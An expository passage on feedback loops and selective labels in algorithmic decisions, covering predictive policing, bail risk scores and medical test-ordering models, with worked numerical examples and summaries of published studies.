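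Real systems come close to that case. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied a deployment in which PredPol marked the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each district every shift. A box just below the cut-off had no chance of a directed visit on that shift. To make the weights usable, a force would have to send some patrols at random, as tax offices do with some audits. It would also have to know each place's chance of a visit, which is hard when officers decide where to spend their unassigned time.

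The repair also relies on the urn model's assumptions. If officers in A write up conduct that they would ignore in B, weighting does not remove that difference. If patrols deter crime, there is no fixed λ_A to learn, because it depends on how often the officer visits A.

Vendors have tried simpler measures. Robert Cheetham, who created HunchLab, a rival to PredPol, told The Markup that his company evened out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received (*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, 2021). PredPol's founders devised a change to their algorithm that spread predictions more evenly between racial groups, but they found that it made the forecasts less accurate, and the company did not adopt it. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

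### Victim reports and who makes them

PredPol's main answer to the feedback argument was that it did not use incidents that officers discovered. In a post on common myths about its product, PredPol (2019) wrote that its information came directly from victims, and that patrols were meant to deter crime, leaving nobody to arrest. If both points hold, the urn is the wrong model, because officers add nothing to the record.

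In practice the separation was incomplete. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, worked with Gizmodo to examine 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police agencies. Police and outside experts told the reporters that the automatic feed of crime reports included incidents entered by officers. Four agencies used the software to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice.

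At Buena Vista, a housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, police made 121 arrests in under three years, some for trespassing by people banned from the site. Elgin's deputy chief said the algorithm used data on these incidents and on emergency calls. The software predicted 2,900 crimes there over 29 months, against 154 in a mostly white area four miles away. The deputy chief said officers were at Buena Vista because of police programmes focused on the complex, not because of the predictions. The case therefore shows that police activity affected the predictions, but not that officers acted on them.

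Even data that come only from victim reports can mislead. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used a large survey from Bogotá, Colombia, that asks residents of each district whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. Akpinar and colleagues simulated about six years of crime from the survey's victim rates, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 hot spots, each one kilometre square.

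Usaquén had the highest share of victims of any district and the lowest reporting rate. The model gave it only 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126% of what it should have had. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where reporting was low, needed 2.7 times as much crime to become a hot spot as a square in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crime made similar errors, so the errors came from the reports rather than the particular algorithm.

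Akpinar and colleagues then divided each forecast by its district's reporting rate. This is inverse-probability weighting again, using the chance of a report instead of the chance of a patrol. It brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth but often picked the wrong squares, because one rate for a whole district cannot show which of its squares had the most unreported crimes. Fixing that would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) presents a way to fit such crime models when some events are missing and tests it on a similar simulation.

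The Bogotá simulation contains no patrols, so its errors stay the same size. In a real city they could grow or shrink, because policing may change how willing people are to report crime. The Markup cites research in New York in which higher rates of police force led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems. If crime reports fall in the same way, heavy policing could lower the model's estimate of crime in an area.

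### What field studies have measured

Researchers have derived a runaway loop mathematically and produced one in simulations, and several field studies have measured single steps of it. No published field study appears to have measured the whole loop in a working police force.

The most direct experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports its effects on crime, along with those of a similar trial in Kent, England. Each day in Los Angeles, the algorithm and a police analyst each prepared a map of 20 boxes, and the officers received one of the two at random. They didn't know there were two kinds of map. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

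Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests from the trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but so much more crime occurred in the algorithm's boxes that arrests per crime were no higher. In the Foothill division they were lower, at 8.5% against 14.9%. This is some evidence against the assumption that officers find more crime in a place simply because a map sent them there.

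The trial was not designed to detect a loop, however. The map was chosen at random each day, so any distortion that built up in the records over months would have affected both kinds of day. The analysts used for comparison also planned from past crime. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) note that the Los Angeles analysis did not look at where police concentrate after long use. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found feedback with both predictive software and ordinary hot spots policing, in which police map past crime with simpler statistics. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction depends on what a city's records contain at the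 start.

Brantingham and colleagues, whose research PredPol's algorithm is based on, limit their conclusion to forecasts of reported property crime. They write that pessimism may be warranted if a police force bases its forecasts on arrests, or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

Another trial suggests that patrols sometimes find too little crime to sustain a feedback loop. In a randomised experiment in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues describe, officers made about 20,000 hot spot patrols and only 4 arrests, while serious violence fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. So few arrests could hardly have changed any forecast, but the fall in violence could, because the later records used to train a model would show less crime in the places that officers had patrolled.

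Jabri found both effects in one city. She studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 it added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that determined the boxes. The software went on computing the old boxes in the background without sending them to officers, which gave Jabri a set of places that the old settings would have targeted but officers were no longer told to visit. She estimated what sending a box to officers did to the incidents recorded there:

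- Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%.
- Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly as many as the average box had to begin with.
- Traffic incidents also rose, though the evidence for this was weak.

The gunshot calls matter most for the loop because they were an input to the forecast. A prediction changed police activity, which produced more of the data that would raise the next prediction. But serious crime, most of which was also an input, fell by about six times as much as these calls rose, so the total count recorded in a targeted box probably shrank. With these inputs, the loop would tend to send officers elsewhere. Jabri concludes that the loop's direction depends on which crimes a force chooses to predict, and a force that used traffic offences might see the opposite. She had no records of where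 officers went, and she did not follow the forecasts over later years.

Deterrence also makes residents' reports a less independent check, because patrols can reduce the crime that residents would report. The University of Cambridge describes an experiment on the London Underground in which regular patrols of station platforms reduced both crime and emergency calls. Only 3% of the reduction in platform crime occurred while officers were scheduled to be there. A forecast built on such calls would underestimate how much crime there would be if the patrols stopped.

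The deterrent effect makes accuracy difficult to test. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reduced this problem by studying Plainfield, New Jersey, where officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. Officers had been in only 129 of 23,760 predicted places, by coincidence. The reporters removed those and checked the other 23,631 against later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate for burglary was 0.1%.

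Few 500-foot boxes have a burglary on any given shift, so a low rate does not by itself show that the forecasts were worse than chance. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day during the period, so most were bound to be wrong. The Plainfield results are not evidence of a feedback loop either, because no one acted on the predictions.

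The larger obstacle is missing data. Of the 38 agencies in The Markup's investigation, only Plainfield supplied more than a few days of records on when officers were in predicted boxes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that other agencies said they had no such data or that it wasn't public. To measure a feedback loop, a researcher would need records of officers' visits to predicted boxes, the successive forecasts, and whether each incident report came from a resident or an officer. Some areas would also have to go without forecasts for years, as a holdout group, to show how the records change when no model directs patrols.

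### Current systems and the law

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, which had bought HunchLab in 2018. SoundThinking took on Geolitica's engineers and some of its algorithms, but said it had not bought the code for predicting crime.

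Police still use forecasts elsewhere. Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018, according to Semsar and colleagues, who criticise the city for not first evaluating the tools' long-term effects. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a West Midlands Police model that predicts knife crime as an example of a system in use. It lists feedback loops among the risks of such systems, on the grounds that arrests are a poor proxy for offending.

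Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, which are what PredPol and its successors produce. The Act also mentions feedback loops by name and requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning while in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. But most of the police uses it classes as high-risk concern individuals, so this duty may not apply to a map of likely burglaries either.

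Britain has no statute specific to predictive policing. Police forces must follow data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached that duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The duty also applies when a force adopts crime forecasts, but it does not forbid them.

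The United States has no federal law on predictive policing, and rules vary by city. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, banned it in 2020. Oakland, which Lum and Isaac had used for their simulation, followed in January 2021.

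## Bail decisions: outcomes seen only for people who are released

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant or keep them in jail until trial. A release counts as a failure if the defendant misses a court date or commits a new crime before the trial. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a court can't check its decisions to jail people the way a police force can check its crime map by sending an officer to a neglected area.

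Many judges see a risk score when they decide bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places whose courts use such tools. Judges often override the score, but when they follow it, the score also affects the data for its next version. Defendants with high scores are more likely to be jailed, and the data can't show that a jailed defendant's score was too high because no one sees what that person would have done if released.

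### The formal setting

Let Z be 1 if the judge releases a defendant and 0 if not. Let Y\* be the outcome under release, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Every defendant has a Y\*, including those in jail, for whom it describes what would have happened. The recorded label is

Y = Z × Y\*.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write Y\* for a defendant's outcome if released, Y for the recorded outcome and Z for the release decision. Y equals Y\* for released defendants and is 0 for jailed defendants, whatever their Y\*. An analyst who ignored Z would therefore treat the jailed defendants, whom judges trusted least, as having behaved perfectly.

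Most developers avoid that mistake by training only on released defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that such a model estimates how often people with certain features fail if a judge chose to release them, not how often all people with those features would fail. Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias.

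Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of the 700 fail, a rate of 15%. The failure rate if judges had released everyone is

P(Y\* = 1) = 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × u,

where u is the unknown failure rate of the 300 people in jail. If none of them would have failed, the total is 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%. If all of them would have, it is 405 in 1,000, or 40.5%. The range is 30 points wide because judges jailed 30% of defendants. Unlike a margin of error, it doesn't shrink as cases accumulate, and a million cases with the same release rate would leave it just as wide. Economists call this kind of analysis *partial identification*: working out which values are compatible with the data when the data can't settle on one.

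### What each assumption adds

Narrowing the range requires assumptions about the people in jail. Two more facts about the 1,000 defendants help to show what different assumptions achieve.

- Half of the defendants have a past conviction. Judges released 250 of these 500, and 60 failed (24%). They released 450 of the 500 without a conviction, and 45 failed (10%).
- One lenient judge handled 200 of the cases and released 180 defendants, of whom 32 failed.

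| Assumption | Failure rate if judges released everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% to 40.5% |
| On average, jailed defendants are at least as risky as released ones | 15% to 40.5% |
| All judges receive comparable defendants | 16% to 26% |
| Jailed and released defendants are equally risky if they have the same record | 17% |
| Jailed and released defendants are equally risky | 15% |

The third row uses the lenient judge, who jailed only 20 of 200 people. Releasing everyone would have led to between 32 and 52 failures, a range of 10 percentage points. If all judges receive comparable defendants, the failure rate under universal release is the same for each judge's caseload, so it must lie within every judge's range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that, among defendants who are alike in every relevant respect, the most lenient decision-maker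 gives the best lower bound.

The last two rows each give a single number, but they rest on the least plausible assumptions. Judges try to jail the riskier defendants, so jailed and released defendants should differ. The lenient judge's results also count against the 15% figure, which is just below the range of 16% to 26%, although a gap this small could be due to chance with 200 cases.

### Information that is missing from the data

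The 17% estimate comes from inverse-probability weighting, the method that corrected the patrol counts. Judges released half of the defendants with a past conviction, so each one released counts twice, once for himself and once for a defendant with a past conviction who was kept in jail. This works only if, among people with the same recorded features, nothing else affects both the judge's decision and the outcome.

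Suppose judges also notice whether a relative has come to court and offered the defendant a place to stay. Among the 500 people with a conviction, judges release the 250 who have such a relative, and 24% of them fail. They jail the other 250, half of whom would have failed, so the true rate for the whole group is 37%. If the records don't show whether a relative came, weighting still gives 24%, because it applies the released people's failure rate to the jailed people. The estimate for all 1,000 defendants is 17%, when the true rate is 23.5%.

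More cases or a better model wouldn't fix this error, because no released person in the data resembles the people without relatives. An analyst also can't detect the error from the records. Weighting the patrols avoided this problem because the chance of a visit depended only on the area, which was in the data.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, developed a way to compare a model with judges that still works when judges have such extra information. They call it *contraction*, because it starts with the people a lenient judge released and makes that group smaller. Suppose a stricter judge also had 200 cases, released 140 people and saw 22 of them fail. The comparison works like this:

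1. Take the 180 people whom the lenient judge released. All their outcomes are known.
2. Let the model rank them by risk, without access to their outcomes.
3. Jail the 40 riskiest on paper, which leaves 140 released, as many as the stricter judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 140.

If 18 of the 40 had failed, 14 failures remain, compared with 22 for the stricter judge, so the model does better with the same number of people in jail. Every outcome in this comparison really happened, so it doesn't matter what the judges knew.

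Contraction can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom the lenient judge jailed, so it can't test a release rate above 90%. The 20 people whom that judge jailed stay in jail during the test, so the tested policy is partly the judge's. A model that disagreed strongly with the judge about those 20 might do better or worse on its own. The result can also be imprecise, because it depends on one judge's caseload, or a few judges' if the analyst pools them.

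### The New York results and the objections

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, along with other methods, to compare an algorithm with judges in New York City. In their simulations, jailing the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. For the 1,000 defendants above, that would mean up to about 26 fewer failures or about 126 fewer people in jail. A real court would see gains this large only if judges followed the ranking.

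Critics can reply that judges have aims other than the one the algorithm was built for. A judge may accept more missed court dates to prevent one violent crime, or may hesitate to jail a parent. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem as *omitted payoffs bias*. If it applies, the algorithm does better than judges only at a task they weren't doing. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two of the most likely other aims. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. That leaves aims that the records don't measure, such as keeping a family together.

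The economist Ashesh Rambachan addressed the objection with a test that allows for judges' own preferences and for information missing from the data. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, given defendants' characteristics. The remaining judges may be making sound choices, or they may be making mistakes that the available data can't reveal.

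Guerdan and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a model's label often only stands in for the outcome people want to predict. Records of new arrests, for example, omit many new crimes, though fewer where police patrol heavily. This error would remain even if everyone were released, because it comes from how crimes are recorded rather than from who is observed.

The judges being compared must also have similar caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly sits on days with minor cases, low failure rates may reflect the defendants rather than the judge's decisions. Researchers therefore compare judges in the same court over the same period, where cases are often assigned almost at random. But Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, note that random assignment isn't enough, because the judge must also affect the outcome only through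 the decision to release. A judge who releases many people and also sets strict conditions for them would make release look safer than it would be elsewhere. A much higher release rate might also weaken deterrence, which comparisons between existing judges would not reveal.

### Bounds when judges disagree

Many studies of judges also assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in how much risk they accept. A lenient judge would then release everyone a stricter judge releases, plus some others. Statistical tests often reject this assumption, and records from panels where several judges rule on the same case often contradict it too.

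Kolesár and colleagues derived bounds that don't need the assumption. They also proved that making the assumption often wouldn't narrow the bounds in bail cases, where one of the two possible outcomes is already known because someone in jail can't commit pretrial misconduct. They then used data on New York City's bail judges to evaluate two policies.

Under the first policy, judges release everyone, as Kentucky did for some defendants. The bounds were informative without further assumptions, and they suggest that the newly released people would fail more often than those whom judges already release. The second policy is a quota that makes the strictest 90% of judges raise their release rates to match the most lenient 10%. The quota changes fewer decisions than universal release, but it is harder to evaluate because it doesn't specify whom judges must release. Judges might fill it with people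 whom no judge had ever released, so the data alone did not narrow the range of possible failure rates among the newly released. Kolesár and colleagues obtained informative bounds by limiting how often judges in New York could disagree, based on an estimate from the records of judge panels in São Paulo.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use partial identification to study a question regulators ask, which is whether another algorithm could be more accurate without being less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each of two groups, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' rates of receiving a given decision. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. With selective labels, the error rates of the algorithm and its alternatives all depend on the missing outcomes.

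Their solution is to fill in every missing outcome in the existing algorithm's favour, by assuming that its prediction was right. Suppose it recommends jail for 100 people charged with a certain offence. Judges released 60 of them anyway, and 9 failed. In the best case for the algorithm, all 40 people who were jailed would also have failed, so it would be right about 49 people and wrong about 51. A rule that released all 100 would be wrong about 49, so it would be slightly more accurate even in this case. If none of the 40 would have failed, the new rule would be wrong about 9 people and the old one about 91. The new rule is therefore better whatever the missing outcomes are, provided it doesn't widen the gap between the groups.

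Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that, in general, if the existing algorithm is off the frontier even under its most favourable filling, a single replacement improves accuracy for both groups under every possible filling, without making the gap worse. A regulator could then require the replacement without knowing what any jailed defendant would have done. An algorithm that passes the test may still be inferior, because the true outcomes may be less favourable to it than that filling. The method also requires both failures and successes to be recorded among released people for every combination of features, so it cannot be used for kinds of defendants whom judges never release. Applications to real data are still in preparation.

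### Treating consistent decisions as labels

Some defendants have no chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. Weighting can't help with these defendants, just as it couldn't help with an area that officers never visited.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to learn from the decision-makers instead. They train a model to predict the human decision, which every record contains. If the predicted chance that the decision will reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they treat the experts' judgment as the true label. For bail, that would mean labeling as failures the people whom nearly every judge would jail. They then train the final model on both the real and filled-in labels, and can use weighting for the remaining cases.

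De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county learns about later placements outside the home only for the investigated reports. Adding the filled-in labels made almost no difference, because workers rejected few kinds of reports consistently enough to qualify. The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers were consistent and correct about many rejected reports. In that version, a model trained only on investigated reports overestimated the risk of the others, and an ordinary test on investigated reports did not detect the error. Adding the filled-in labels corrected it.

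The approach depends on experts being right when they agree. If all judges share a prejudice, the model learns it from the filled-in labels as if it were fact. Those labels are self-confirming, because no outcome can contradict them. Agreement is also weak evidence about risk when a statute requires judges to jail someone, since they haven't predicted anything. The method doesn't help with information that only judges see. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version in simulations with selective labels, where that version performed best in every setting except the one in which it is known to fail.

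### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

Other researchers change the decisions so that they can observe the missing outcomes. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) study rules that release people, or grant them loans, when their predicted chance of success reaches a fixed cut-off.

Suppose a court releases defendants only if its model gives them at least an 80% chance of success. The model gives defendants without a permanent address a 70% chance, although 90% of them would succeed. The court jails them all, so it gets no new evidence about them for retraining. If the model had instead predicted 90% for a group with a true rate of 70%, the court would have released them, seen three in ten fail, and corrected the prediction. With a fixed cut-off, the court can therefore correct overestimates that lead to release, while underestimates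 that lead to jail can persist indefinitely.

Kilbertus and colleagues give a release a utility of 1 − c if the person succeeds and −c if the person fails, where c is the cut-off, and give a refusal a utility of zero. Releasing the group without addresses would gain 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 per person on average. But in data from a court that released none of them, a rule that releases the group and one that refuses it get the same score. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the rule with the best score on such data can therefore be worse than the best available rule, although a model may happen to extrapolate correctly from other defendants.

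Repeated retraining doesn't solve the problem. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), proves that under certain conditions a series of fixed cut-off rules that starts out too strict never reaches the best rule, even when that rule is among the options. In a lending example, starting with a minimum credit score of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the lender collected.

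The remedy is a partly random rule, in which the chance of release rises with the predicted chance of success but is never zero. If the court released one in 20 people without an address, it would see 20 outcomes from 400 such defendants, and about 18 would be successes. Weighting would also become reliable, because the rule would set each person's chance of release from recorded features alone. A judge's unrecorded impressions would affect release only if the judge could overrule the draw. In experiments with synthetic and real data, Kilbertus and colleagues found that such rules did better than fixed cut-offs on both utility and fairness when predictions were imperfect. With perfect predictions, a fixed cut-off would be best, because random decisions would only add mistakes.

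### The ethics of random release

Experimenting with bail decisions would put defendants' liberty and other people's safety at risk, whereas a lender's experiments risk money. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) observes that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also harder, because the systems that need testing are unproven.

A court that wants better labels never needs to jail anyone at random, because people in jail have no recorded outcome, so jailing them reveals nothing about Y\*. It can release everyone it would have released anyway, plus a few randomly chosen people it would otherwise have jailed, whose outcomes it can then observe.

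The harm from those extra releases falls mainly on the public. Suppose a court handles 10,000 defendants, would normally jail 3,000, and releases 150 of these at random. If 40% of the 150 miss a court date or commit a new crime, there are 60 more failures. The court can then estimate the failure rate among the people it would normally jail to within about 8 percentage points. The range of possible failure rates if everyone were released narrows from 30 points to about 5. Whether that is worth 60 failures depends on how serious they are, and possible victims have no say in the random releases.

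There are also objections of principle, since two defendants with the same history would be treated differently at random, and a judge might have to release someone they believe is dangerous. But defendants are legally innocent, and Liu, Raji and colleagues write that detention should therefore be reserved for those at greatest risk. A court that never checks its predictions about jailed people can't show that it meets that standard. Chance also affects release already, because when cases are randomly assigned to judges, the same defendant may have a 90% chance of release before one judge and 70% before another.

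A court could reduce the danger by limiting random release to people just below the cut-off and excluding serious violent charges. It could then lower the cut-off in small steps if those people did well. This would be slow to help a group that the model rates far too harshly, such as defendants without an address if the model gave them a 30% chance of success.

Courts can also learn without randomising release. A policy like Kentucky's reveals outcomes for everyone in an eligible category and treats them all alike, although it exposes the public to more risk at once if the category is badly chosen. Another option is to randomise which cases come with a risk score and leave every decision to the judge. This tests whether the score improves decisions, but it adds outcomes only for defendants whom judges release because the score was shown or withheld.

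## Medical testing: diagnoses found only in patients who are tested

Doctors can check their decisions not to test a patient more easily than judges can check their decisions to jail a defendant. If the doctor missed something serious, the untested patient may come back sicker or die, so later records contain some evidence of the mistake.

Many hospitals use models to help decide who needs a test. Doctors then test more of the patients the model flags, so those patients supply most of the new diagnoses. Developers use these diagnoses as labels to check or retrain the model.

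### Verification bias

*Verification bias* arises when doctors confirm or rule out a disease mainly in patients whose earlier test results were suspicious. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published an early correction for it in 1983.

Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 400 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) is 80%. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 healthy patients. Doctors test 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others.

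| | Ill | Healthy | Ill and tested | Healthy and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 360 | 855 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 10 | 855 |

The model flagged 360 of the 370 confirmed cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. But the records omit the 90 ill patients whom the model missed and doctors never tested. If the 97% led the hospital to test only 1% of unflagged patients, the figure would rise to 360 of 361, although the model would be no better. The model also looks worse than it is at recognizing healthy patients, because it flagged half of the healthy patients who were tested but only 10% of all healthy patients.

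Begg and Greenes's correction scales up the test results separately for flagged and unflagged patients. Of the 865 unflagged patients who were tested, 10 were ill, so about 100 of all 8,650 unflagged patients should be ill. The same calculation gives 400 for the flagged patients, which brings sensitivity back to 80%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the method assumes only the flag affects who gets tested.

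Doctors usually know more than that. Suppose they still test 865 unflagged patients but pick those who look unwell, and so find 40 of the 100 unflagged patients who are ill. The correction then estimates 400 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%. The uncorrected figure, 360 of 400 or 90%, would be closer to the truth.

The corrected 80% is also imprecise because it depends on only 10 patients. By chance, doctors could easily have found 6 or 14 instead, which would give 87% or 74%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, reports that such corrections fail when a test misses few cases.

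Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies on diagnosing coronary artery disease.

### Labels distorted by unequal testing

Many developers count untested patients as healthy when they train a model, because a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the few people who get the test. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when developers do this and doctors test one group less than another.

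Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 10% of each group is ill. Doctors test 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, chosen at random. If untested patients are recorded as healthy, the records will list 60 ill people in the first group and 30 in the second. A model that can distinguish the groups will estimate the second group's risk as half the first's. If doctors then allocate tests in proportion to those estimates, the first group will again get twice as many tests and the next records will repeat the pattern, as with the restaurant inspections in North and South.

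Chang and colleagues found that unequal testing does not always make a model less accurate for one group. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the groups have the same features and risks, the model can't distinguish them and ranks both equally well. In simulations, large gaps appeared when doctors under-tested the group at higher risk. When they under-tested the group at lower risk, which had fewer cases to miss, the gap in AUC was at most 0.01. Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups and doctors' reasons for testing did not match those signs.

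The same study found that Black patients at a Boston hospital were less likely than white patients to get several common tests, but patients may differ in what tests they need. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and white emergency patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, this reduced the gap in complete blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The gap in blood cultures, which help diagnose serious infections, was 0.9 points. Black patients were 2.1 points more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart muscle damage. A Michigan hospital showed a similar pattern. These gaps are small, don't all run in the same direction, and are far less extreme than in the example above, where one group is tested twice as often.

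### A useful model that looks like a failure

Selective testing made the model in the first example look more sensitive than it was, but it can also make a good model look bad. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) studied models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip tests whose results are nearly certain. They used Stanford patient records to train one model each for troponin, sodium and hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), then simulated using each model on 10,000 test orders from 2020.

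When a model was confident, an alert would advise the doctor not to order the test. The cancelled tests were the easiest to predict, so only harder cases produced results to check the model against. The AUC measured on those cases was up to 20% below the true figure. If doctors followed the alerts, a hospital might therefore underestimate the model and stop using it.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts, such as 5%. The tests then go ahead, and each result counts 20 times. This is inverse-probability weighting with a probability the hospital has set. Results from tests that doctors order despite seeing an alert don't count, because the records may not show why the doctors overrode it. In the simulations, the method recovered the true AUC, but the estimates were noisier when a smaller share of alerts was withheld.

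The burden on patients is small, since they get a blood test that their doctor already wanted. But the method covers only tests that doctors try to order, so it provides no data on patients for whom no doctor considered a test.

### Heart-attack prediction from ECGs

A model can go badly wrong when doctors use information it lacks to choose whom to test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained models to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the syndrome show clearly on an ECG, but unstable angina, in which blood flow drops without detectable damage to the heart muscle, can occur with a normal ECG. To confirm a blockage, doctors use catheterization, an invasive procedure in which they inject dye into the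 heart's arteries and take X-rays.

A patient with a normal ECG usually gets this procedure only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result, so tested patients with normal ECGs are more likely to be ill than untested ones. Suppose that 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. In each group, 100 people have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show, and another 250 in the abnormal group have a form that it can. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among those with normal ECGs, they test 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy.

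| ECG | Tested patients who are ill | Untested patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 315 of 900 (35%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is the more dangerous one. Among untested patients the opposite is true. In general, for patients with a given ECG, the odds of hidden disease among those tested are

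π/(1 − π) × a/b,

where π is the share of these patients with hidden disease, a is the chance that doctors test someone who has it, and b is the chance that they test someone who doesn't. For the normal ECGs, that is 100/900 × 0.8/0.1, or 80 ill to 90 healthy. Among untested patients, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b, which gives 20 ill to 810 healthy.

In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and hidden disease was common. With the most selective testing, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once hidden cases made up about 35% to 40% of all cases. When 70% of cases were hidden, the AUC was 0.378, and weighting patients by their chance of being tested given the ECG alone did not change it. Weighting that also used the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.638, and so did training the model only on visible disease.

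Schubert and colleagues then used real ECGs from two sources. One was the Nightingale dataset, which covers the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. They took three existing ECG models and trained them further on 2,437 visits that were followed by catheterization within ten days, to predict which patients would get a stent or bypass surgery. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits after which patients had neither catheterization nor a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion. Nobody knows which of these patients had a blockage, so they counted major cardiac events within 30 days, which followed 12.7% of the visits.

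The other source was a hospital in Chongqing, China, with 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients. All the patients had X-rays of their heart arteries, and their records list the form of disease. The researchers trained a separate model for each form and applied these models to the Nightingale patients.

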